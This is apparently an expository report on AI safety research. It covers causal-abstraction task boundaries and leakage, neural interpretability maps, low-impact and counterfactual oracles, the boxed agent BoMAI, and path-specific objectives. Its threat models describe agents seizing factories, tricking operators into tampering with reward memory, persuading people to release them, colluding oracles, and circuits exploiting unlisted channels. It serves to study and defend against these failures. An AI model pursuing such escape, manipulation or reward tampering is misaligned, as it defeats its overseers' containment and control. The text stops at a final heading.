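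Calories are a similar summary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a food scientist who replaces the grams of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) in a dish with a single number, 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both come to 36 calories, so the summary is safe only if they have the same effect on whatever the scientist is studying. Xia and Bareinboim also require that no chain of causes leave a group of variables and come back to it. A task domain could easily break this rule. If painting cars annoys the neighbours, and their complaints shorten the robot's working day, a causal chain leaves and re-enters any group that includes the painting and the working hours but not the complaints.

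### Measuring the error

Few useful coarse models are exact. In 2016 Chalupka and colleagues built a coarse model of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, from detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. Its predictions were informative but only roughly correct. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that scientific models are generally like this, and they define the size of the error as the largest gap between the two routes:

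error = max over allowed interventions i and contexts u of distance(detailed result, summarised with τ; coarse result of ω(i))

They match the contexts of the two models in whichever way makes this number smallest. The coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction if the error is at most α, and an exact one if the error is zero. The researcher chooses the distance and can give zero weight to variables that do not matter for the purpose.

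The maximum can be too strict because it counts even unlikely ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. A heater with a fan will probably warm a room evenly to 70°F, although superheating one corner and freezing the rest could give the same average. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an error that weights each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention by its probability. In *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023) also average over the whole list of interventions, weighting them equally unless the modeller decides otherwise.

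### Leakage across a task boundary

These definitions suggest a way to draw a boundary around a task. The construction below is this report's own.

1. The designers write a coarse model and split its variables into task variables, which the agent may set, and outside variables.
2. They permit an action only if it translates into an intervention on task variables alone.
3. For each such action, they compare the two predictions for the outside variables and treat the gap as leakage:

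leakage(a) = distance(outside variables after a in the detailed model, outside variables after ω(a) in the coarse model)

4. They forbid any action whose leakage exceeds a small limit α.

The third step is necessary because an action can pass the second step and still do damage. For example, changing the object's mass translated to doing nothing in the coarse model, yet it doubled both energies.

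Suppose the only task variable is the number of pink cars in a town, and the only outside variable is the town's temperature on a certain day next year. In the coarse model, the temperature has a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, and the number of pink cars has no effect on it. The detailed model includes the air, and painting cars in the ordinary way disturbs the air in ways that the robot cannot predict. The temperature therefore has the same mean and standard deviation as in the coarse model, which represents these chaotic effects only as noise.

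The next table compares four ways of painting 990 cars. All four translate into the same coarse intervention. The distance is the total variation distance between the two sets of temperature probabilities.

| Way of painting 990 cars | Mean temperature | Standard deviation | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary painting | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A process that warms the town slightly | 16 | 5 | 0.08 |
| A process that warms the town a great deal | 25 | 5 | 0.68 |
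| Ordinary painting, plus controlling the weather to keep it average | 15 | 1 | 0.65 |

With a limit of 0.1, the designers permit the first two and forbid the others. In the last row, the agent takes over for the sake of tidiness. This does not change the average temperature, but the detailed model predicts much less variation than the coarse one, so the takeover counts as leakage.

This works only if the distance compares probabilities. Beckers and colleagues' error measure instead compares individual outcomes, context by context. The designers could match the contexts so that the coarse model's noise reproduced the weather for one exact set of arm movements, but because the weather is chaotic, the same matching would be wrong for nearly all other sets. With enough different movements, the worst average gap approaches 5.6 degrees, the gap between two unrelated temperatures. Comparing probabilities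 avoids this for the same reason that counting only foreseeable effects does, and it has the same weakness, since the answer depends on how much the predictor knows about the air.

The construction has a clear advantage over measuring distance from a baseline of inaction, because the coarse model can include the ordinary consequences of success. Suppose it contains an equation under which people who own pink cars talk about them. Painting a car pink then changes what people talk about, but both routes predict the change, so it isn't leakage. If the agent silenced the owners to keep the town as it was, the two routes would give different results. The test would also catch an agent that offset its cancer cure by killing people, as long as the coarse model included the cure's effect on the death rate.

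But this moves the value judgement into the coarse model's equations. The designers have to decide which consequences belong there, and a carelessly written equation permits effects they did not mean to allow. Missing variables also remain a problem. If the model has no variable for who controls the car factories, an agent could seize them to paint its 990 cars without any leakage, provided the seizure did not affect the weather.

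Errors in the agent's world model matter too, because the agent uses that model for the detailed route. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the coarse model exactly abstracts the world model, and the world model is always within α of the truth, then the coarse model is within kα of the truth, where k is the greatest factor by which summarising magnifies an error. For some summaries k is large. In a close election, for example, a world model that is wrong about one vote out of a million can be wrong about the winner.

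### Actions that are not on the list

The coarse model is guaranteed to be accurate only for the interventions its designers considered. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every additional action adds a condition that a causal model must satisfy, so a model can be valid for a small set of actions and fail for a larger one. The cholesterol model is valid if the only available drug raises LDL and HDL equally. It becomes invalid when someone invents a drug that raises LDL alone, although nothing about the human body has changed. A more capable agent has more actions available, so it is more likely to find one for which the coarse model is wrong.

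The designers could restrict the agent to actions they have checked, but the strawberry task requires inventions nobody has thought of yet. They could instead have the agent calculate the leakage of each new action before taking it. This covers new actions, but it relies on the agent's world model in the situations where people have the least experience to check it against.

Average error is an especially unsafe measure for an agent that optimises. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to carry out a coarse intervention, of which 999 have a leakage of 0.001 and one has a leakage of 1. The average is only about 0.002, but if the exceptional way also gives the highest task score, an optimising agent will choose it every time. Weighting errors by probability is reasonable for a heater, which does not search for unusual ways to warm a room, but the boundary for an agent that does search needs to be based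 on the worst-case leakage over all actions, including those the designers have not listed.

We must also decide what counts as acting on a task variable *only*. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary just as before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until the result matches her prediction, and she concludes that she was right, although by this standard no experiment could have proved her wrong.

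They prove that the problem is hard to avoid. Four rules for matching actions to interventions all seem reasonable:

- An action whose results match those of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

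Any interpretation that follows all four is circular in Sofia's way, so every causal model that fits the observational data passes. For a task boundary, a circular rule for permitting actions does little harm, since it amounts to permitting only actions with zero leakage. It becomes harmful if designers treat the agent's record of permitted actions as evidence that the coarse model is correct, because the rule has already excluded every action that could have contradicted the model.

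One solution Jørgensen and colleagues consider is to count only the simplest action that carries out an intervention. Suppose a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of them take up hard exercise to protect their hearts. Smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so those people's results do not show the effect of smoking alone. The rule would also exclude offsetting by a low-impact agent, because curing cancer and then killing people is not the simplest way to cure cancer.

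But whether a coarse model is correct depends on how the designers measure simplicity. In another of their examples, a person can move to any of three squares on the left, two of which give a reward and one a penalty. A coarse model predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the squares at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the prediction is wrong, because the person always goes to the nearest square, which gives the penalty.

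*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings many existing definitions under one mathematical framework and adds a stronger one. The usual definitions require only that the coarse model predict the effects of interventions correctly. *Mechanism-level* abstraction also requires each mechanism in the coarse model, such as the equation that connects solvent to the alarm, to match a specific part of the detailed model. This should make a coarse model less likely to qualify only because two errors cancel. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet the stronger condition.

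### Finding the coarse variables in a neural network

The detailed models so far have had equations that people can read. A modern agent's world model is more likely to be spread across a neural network's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons pass from layer to layer. The designers then need a map from those activations to coarse variables such as the number of pink cars. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use causal abstraction for a similar purpose. They propose a simple algorithm and look for a map under which intervening on the activations has the same effects as intervening on the algorithm.

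Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map always exists if there is no limit on its complexity. Their theorem applies to any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
3. Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
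4. The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to have room for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, if a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any intermediate result from that layer, whether or not the network ever uses that result. The theorem covers interventions that set activations to values that some real input could produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

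Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. To test a map, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that supposedly held this variable with the corresponding part from another sentence, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a complex map, it always did, even in networks with random weights that could not do the task.

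This would be a serious problem for a leakage test. With a flexible enough map, designers could find variables for pink cars and factory ownership in a network that represents neither, and the two routes would give the same result on every example tested. The calculated leakage would be zero, but designers couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do.

One obvious solution is to restrict the map between the network and the coarse model. Most interpretability research uses linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activations but not bend or fold them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of linear maps tracked the network's performance much more closely than that of more flexible maps, and was nearly perfect only after training was complete. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they know of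 no principled way to choose a map in other cases.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but do not think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even a contrived map gives researchers control over the network, since the interventions have the predicted effects. Geiger and colleagues propose to test a map by whether it can explain or predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, which a contrived map may fail to do. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although other researchers have found a small network that does.

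Sutter and colleagues' results support this test, since a complex map they trained on one set of names failed on another. Linear maps have done better in work that Geiger and colleagues cite. Variables located with those maps helped predict whether a model would still answer a question about prices correctly when the currency changed.

For a task boundary, prediction on new inputs is a more relevant standard than control. The designers want to know whether the variable they labelled "factory ownership" will still track who owns the factories when the agent considers a plan unlike any in its training. They can test the map on new names and currencies. They can also invent takeover plans and check whether the variable responds, but this covers only the plans they can think of.

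## Designated output channels as the boundary

A leakage test protects only what the designers' variables represent. Designers can also name one output channel, such as a text message, and try to rule out influence by any other route, rather than listing what the agent must leave alone. Software permissions apply the same idea to today's agents by limiting the files and services a program can reach.

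Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed the standard example, the question-answering oracle, and concluded that even this narrow design is hard to control. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of Bostrom's later chapter on the subject, compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one. Designers who plan to lock a genie in a box may do better to deny it any power to act and ask it for blueprints instead. But an oracle that can write good blueprints can also describe how to build a genie, so the two differ more in how people control them than in what they make possible.

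Yudkowsky rejected some people's hope that an oracle would need no goals at all. He argued that finding a good answer is itself a demanding goal, because the system has to decide what to learn, how to think and which of countless possible answers to give. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". It might, for example, try to get more computers to think with. Designers therefore have to name a channel and also either penalise the use of other routes or make sure that the agent gains nothing from them.

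### Exempting the message from the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein keep the impact penalty on the whole world and make one exception. Let O be the message that the agent sends. They add O to both sides of their coarse-grained measure:

R = max over cells |P(cell | X, O) − P(cell | ¬X, O)|

The comparison is now between a world where the agent is on and sends the message O, and a world where the agent is off but O appears anyway. The effects of the message occur in both worlds, so they cancel out.

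Suppose a company asks an AI which of 1,000 recipes for pink paint it should sell. The AI answers "412", an excellent recipe, and also arranges for a rival's factory to get a new owner, through some channel other than its answer.

| | Chance that pink cars become common | Chance that the factory changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| AI on | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AI off | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| AI on, message is "412" | 0.80 | 0.90 |
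| AI off, message is "412" | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The original penalty compares the first two rows and counts both effects. The new one compares the last two, so it leaves out the pink cars, which follow from the recipe, but still counts the 0.88 change in the chance that the factory changes hands.

The last row needs some explanation, since an AI that is off sends no messages. If O were impossible without the AI, P(cell | ¬X, O) would be undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore add a device that prints a random message when the AI is off. Any particular text may be extremely unlikely, but its probability only has to be above zero. They also put the AI in a box to hide whether it is running. Otherwise, engineers who knew that only the random device was on would be astonished to read sensible advice, and their reaction would make the two worlds differ however well the AI behaved.

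Armstrong and Levinstein call this an *unsafe* output channel because the penalty ignores everything the message causes. If recipe 412 gives off fumes that poison the company's workers, they die in both worlds and R does not change. R also stays the same if the message persuades its reader to build a second AI. The exemption concentrates the danger in the message, where people can at least look for it, but doesn't make the message any less dangerous.

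### Exempting a success instead

The first refinement makes the penalty apply to the message again by replacing the random device with something that writes coherent messages, such as a person, a simple chatbot or a selection of texts from the internet. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI is on. But the AI would have the lowest impact if it imitated the chatbot perfectly, which would make it useless.

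So they exempt a success. Suppose the AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and when it is off, a device picks one at random. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement A. The penalty becomes

R = max over cells |P(cell | X, A) − P(cell | ¬X, A)|

Without the AI, A has a probability of 1/1,000. The AI incurs no penalty for raising this to 60%, because both sides of the formula assume A. But it must make the world where it succeeds resemble one where somebody made a lucky pick. It could not choose a weak company and ruin the other 999, because lucky picks don't usually come with a ruined stock market. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump", meaning that it makes an outcome likely that people might have reached without it.

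A would be dangerous as a goal, because the AI could fake the announcement. Armstrong and Levinstein use it only to select worlds without the AI, where the announcement is reasonable evidence of success. That holds only if the task could realistically succeed by luck. Suppose the task is to cure a cancer, and a random message would describe a real cure once in a trillion tries, while officials would announce a cure by mistake once in a million. In almost every AI-free world with the announcement, the announcement would then be a mistake, so a real cure would count as a large departure from the baseline. The method therefore suits choices among options that people already have. It would not help with the strawberry task, which requires inventions that nobody would make by chance.

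### Splitting the answer between two agents

The second refinement is for tasks that are meant to have a large effect. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth changes a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the laser's x-coordinate and Bob calculates its y-coordinate.

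| Alice | Bob | Result | Whose objective covers this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | the laser misses | Alice's |
| off | on | the laser misses | Bob's |
| on | on | the laser hits | neither |

Alice's objective rewards a correct x-coordinate and penalises impact, but only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the right answer has little impact. Alice is indifferent to all other worlds, and so gives the right answer even if Bob is almost certainly on. Bob's objective is the same, but for the y-coordinate and worlds where Alice is off. The designers make it very likely that both are on, in which case the laser gets both coordinates and hits.

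If Alice hid something harmful in its coordinate, the harm would normally occur even with Bob off, so the penalty would count it. This reasoning doesn't cover a harm that needs both halves. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss such harms in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers short enough to be safe. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, and the question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but nobody has established that all 1,024 of the combined 10-bit messages are safe. If people can check the first half of the answer, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. Otherwise, the two oracles may collude.

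Alice and Bob have less reason to collude, because neither can gain anything in worlds where both are on. Neither can lose anything there either, so the scheme gives them no motive to cause or avoid a joint disaster.

The scheme also fails if the agents can observe their surroundings. A robot that has to act as if Bob were off while it watches Bob work needs a far-fetched explanation for what it sees, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI work out general low-impact rules for worlds where the other is off, such as "don't take over the world", and then build a helper that follows those rules in every world. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if Bob is on" also has a low impact whenever Bob is off, and they know of no easy way to exclude rules like this.

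### A sealed room and a short horizon

All of these schemes need a measure of impact. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design without one, an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) to which the outside world is of no use.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the reward for the current episode only.

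The main causal links are

action → room → reward in this episode

room → outside world → room in the next episode

BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Its actions therefore cannot change the current episode's reward by way of the outside world. In technical terms, BoMAI has no control incentive over the outside world, so seizing power there would not increase its reward.

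BoMAI is meant to become capable, though it starts out knowing little. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of handing over falls to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires BoMAI to consider a vast set of possible world models that includes the true one, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. Cohen and colleagues hope that practical systems can use its safety features.

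### The agent has to believe the diagram

The causal diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with its own world model, which it learns from experience. That experience may not show whether the reward is the number the operator types or the number a particular memory cell in the computer holds. The two are equal as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so models based on either idea predict every past episode perfectly.

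They differ on plans that nobody has tried. Suppose BoMAI could trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the memory cell.

| Plan | Predicted reward if the operator's number counts | Predicted reward if the stored number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Give a good answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trick the operator into changing the memory later | 0.3 | 1 |

With the second model, BoMAI has an incentive to interfere with the outside world, even though the room and its true causal diagram have not changed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, in general, a well-behaved causal diagram does not guarantee a well-behaved agent, because the agent's world model must also match the diagram.

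More data of the same kind will not help, because both models fit it equally well. Cohen and colleagues instead make BoMAI favour the first kind of model from the start. They represent each world model as a simple computer with two memories. One is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and is the only one available while an episode is running. A model's starting probability is proportional to

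β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1, so models that need a lot of memory during an episode start at a disadvantage.

A model of the first kind can hold the outside world fixed during an episode and compute what happened there afterwards, using the unlimited memory. A model of the second kind must output each reward during the episode, so it has to predict what the operator will later do outside using only the limited memory. Suppose the first needs 10,000 cells and the second 10,100. If they are otherwise equally likely and β is 0.9, the second starts out 0.9^100 times as probable as the first, or about 1 to 38,000. This ratio never changes, because the two make the same predictions about everything BoMAI observes. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model, so it uses the first.

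### What the theorem establishes

To turn this into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues had to define a harmless world model. The idea is that the reward should not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions have caused. Real outside events do not cause a model's output, which is only a number in a computer, so the definition refers to a real feature that the output matches. A world model *models* a real feature, such as the number the operator types, if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as that feature would have under every possible sequence of actions. The model is *benign* if it models some feature that, in each episode, does not depend on any outside event caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. A model based on the operator's number is benign, unlike one based on the memory cell or one whose rewards correspond to nothing in the real world.

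The theorem relies on the *space requirements assumption*, which is that any model that is accurate enough about the consequences of BoMAI's actual behaviour, but not benign, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model. The proof has three steps.

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
2. If β is small enough, the chosen model probably ends up needing no more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
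3. By the assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than this must be benign.

The probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes this takes or how small β has to be. A very small β also lowers the starting probability of the true model, which generally loosens the limit that Cohen and colleagues prove on BoMAI's need for its mentor. For the early episodes, they argue only informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

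The assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and its surroundings should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in a public ranking of agents for simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that performed better than the median. The widest layer had 20 neurons for a task with 2 state variables, 64 for one with 6, and 400 for one with 24. But a harder version of that last task, also with 24 variables, took 1,600, so memory depends on difficulty as well as size. Cohen and colleagues claim only to have shown that the assumption is testable. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it.

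### The reader carries the message out

No matter how well the designers seal the room, the operator eventually leaves it after reading everything BoMAI wrote. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which a person playing an oracle surprisingly often persuaded another person to release it.

BoMAI's short horizon removes the motive for this kind of persuasion, but BoMAI still has a motive to be convincing. It earns its reward by satisfying the operator, so its answers have to be correct only where the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this very dangerous. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operator will know more about the problem in later episodes and can ask BoMAI for the best argument against a new proposal. The operator can keep adjusting the procedure, which would not be possible with an agent that might take over the world after one mistake.

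Their 2021 paper adds two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the same sealed room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the other, the operator reads BoMAI's text and then states a probability p that an event will happen. BoMAI's score is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not, so it scores best by helping the operator predict accurately. To keep BoMAI from arranging the events, Cohen and colleagues have it forecast them as if its actions could not affect them.

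BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, although its reward would not depend on whether the harm then occurred. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously, but they answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

These replies deal with harm that BoMAI has a reason to cause, but they are weaker against accidents. An agent that is indifferent to the outside world has no motive to poison a river, but it also has no reason to mention that its recipe for paint will do so. The recipe earns the full reward if it impresses the operator, so the operator's judgement is the only safeguard against the poisoning.

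### Answers that change what they predict

Some answers affect the world because people believe them. If an oracle predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could then choose an answer partly for the effects that answer would have.

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to. After it answers, there is a small chance of an *erasure*, in which case nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.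 With F as the quantity in question and o as the oracle's answer, the reward is

−(F − o)² if there is an erasure, plus a term that the oracle cannot influence

0 if there is not.

The oracle is therefore scored only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer goes unread. Manipulating readers would earn it nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero if anyone reads the answer. As with BoMAI, the oracle has to believe that its reward works this way, and the automatic scoring system has to be safe from tampering.

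Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies under these rules. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and the company then earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

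An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer would instead look for a prediction that confirms itself. Here that is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This prediction would be perfectly accurate, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy. In the experiment, its error fell to zero only when nobody read its answers.

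The design also limits what people can ask. The scoring system must be able to check the answer without human help, so people can ask an oracle whether a medical treatment works only if somebody will test the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

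Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for the message lets the agent cause any effect through the reader without penalty. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, gains nothing from the reader's reaction, but the reaction still happens, and the oracle's reward gives it no reason to consider whether the reaction will be harmful.

### Effects outside the labelled channel

All of this assumes that the message is the agent's only way to affect the outside world. Engineers label certain wires on a computer as inputs and outputs, but the rest of the machine still draws current, gives off heat and responds to its surroundings.

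*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. The algorithm repeatedly varied the designs, tested each one on real hardware, and kept those that scored best. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well even though they did not oscillate stably. They were picking up radio signals from nearby computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial, and amplifying them. These signals were steady enough over the test's 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. Nobody had given the circuits a radio input, and the algorithm contained no representation of radio.

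Some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Others stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

In each case, the unplanned connection let the surroundings affect the circuit. The experiment shows that a search with no understanding of physics can use connections the engineers never listed, as long as they improve the score. It does not show a machine sending anything out through an unlabelled channel, but the engineers' list of outputs comes from the same incomplete description of the hardware, so it could be incomplete too.

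The two main designs respond to the problem differently. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass room surrounded by a near-vacuum and then by concrete, meant to stop every known way for information to travel. They think a government or a large company could afford to build it. BoMAI's short horizon adds some protection, because a signal that escapes is useful to BoMAI only if it can raise the reward before the episode ends. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty applies to effects by any route, including routes that nobody has blocked, but only if the agent's world model predicts the effects.

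Even a careful model may miss them, because no model matches the world exactly. Layzell's circuits relied on tiny electrical effects that engineers normally try to eliminate. When he simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits, none of them oscillated.

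## Limiting what the agent has a motive to control

Layzell's circuits picked up radio signals because doing so improved their scores. Engineers could try to block every such route, or they could leave the routes open and change the score so that the agent gains nothing by using them. The second approach draws the boundary around what the agent aims to affect. A painting robot may stir up the air or distract a shopkeeper, as long as it cannot score better by doing so on purpose. BoMAI works this way, but it needs a sealed room, and most useful agents have to work outside one.

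### When steering a variable pays

Suppose a website's agent chooses which of two articles to show a reader, and its score is the expected number of clicks. Article A gets 0.5 clicks now and changes the reader's tastes so that later articles get 0.9. Article B gets 0.6 now and doesn't change the reader's tastes, so later articles get 0.6. The total is 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B, so the agent shows A.

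The change in tastes is what makes A worth showing. If the agent showed A but the reader's tastes developed as they would have after B, the total would be only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, base their definition on this kind of comparison. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal way of making its decision, there is an alternative decision d such that

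E(U, with X as it would be after d) ≠ E(U)

where U is the agent's total score. On the left, the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects, and only X responds to d.

Designers can sometimes rule out a control incentive without knowing any numbers. They draw the causal model as a diagram and look for a chain of arrows

action → X → score

with any number of other variables in between. Everitt and colleagues prove that if there is no such chain, there is no control incentive over X. If there is one, some set of numbers would create an incentive, though the real numbers may not. The test depends on the diagram being right, and it does not show how strong an incentive is.

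The chain has to start at the agent's action. Under an earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an agent had an incentive over X whenever it would benefit from being able to set X at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a chess program would then always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

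### Scoring an action as if tastes had taken their usual course

The website's designers could try to reward good tastes, but they would have to decide which tastes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. Another is the machinery that computes the agent's reward, because an agent that altered it might also remove the punishment for altering it. A company's share price can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may count as market manipulation.

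Their solution is to score each action as if the delicate variables had followed the course they would have taken under a default action:

score of a = E(U after a, with the delicate variables as they would be after the default action)

A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the score without passing through a delicate variable. In the click example, the default is an action that does not change the reader's tastes, so later clicks are 0.6 for both articles.

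| | Clicks now | Later clicks | Total | Later clicks with default tastes | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Article B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

B now wins. The agent has no reason to change the reader's tastes, and no reason to preserve them either.

The agent can still respond to a delicate variable that changes for some other reason. In a simple test environment that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can clear it only by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent computes its score as if the person were still on the path. Pushing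 gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way.

That last choice is sensible if the goal is ice cream, but the agent also has no reason to help the person out.

To compute the score, the designers need to estimate what values the delicate variables would have taken. They can simulate a default policy that they trust, use a simple rule for how the variables normally change, or assume the variables keep their present values. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to control those variables.

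### A test on simulated readers

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulation of recommender systems that learn which topics to show. Other researchers built the simulation in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Twenty recommenders run in parallel for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best ones replace the worst, which favours recommenders that make their users more predictable.

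The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a website may fairly win loyalty through good service. They used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy, and averaged the results over 100 runs. All three ways of estimating the default preferences slowed the drift in users' real preferences, and simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

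But the preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the recommender gains nothing from it.

### Why chaos does not saturate the score

Small actions can have chaotic effects large enough to push an impact penalty to its maximum, but a path-specific objective does not penalize disturbances. Suppose the designers of the car-painting robot label the weather and the ownership of factories as delicate. Painting a car changes the path of next year's hurricane, but the objective scores the robot using the weather that would have followed the default action, so the change does not lower its score.

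Seizing the factories no longer helps the robot. The score is calculated as if the factories still belonged to their owners, whose managers would refuse the robot's orders, so under that assumption the plan paints no cars and scores 0. Painting in the ordinary way scores 0.99, so the designers do not have to find a weight μ that makes it the better plan.

A path-specific objective also makes the boundary depend less on how well the agent predicts. If the penalty covers foreseeable effects, an agent that predicts hurricanes perfectly will judge almost every action harmful. With a path-specific objective, the robot may know that painting will send the hurricane to region 17 instead of region 43, but this doesn't change its score for painting. It therefore has no motive to take control of the storm, even to cancel its own effect on it.

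### What indifference costs

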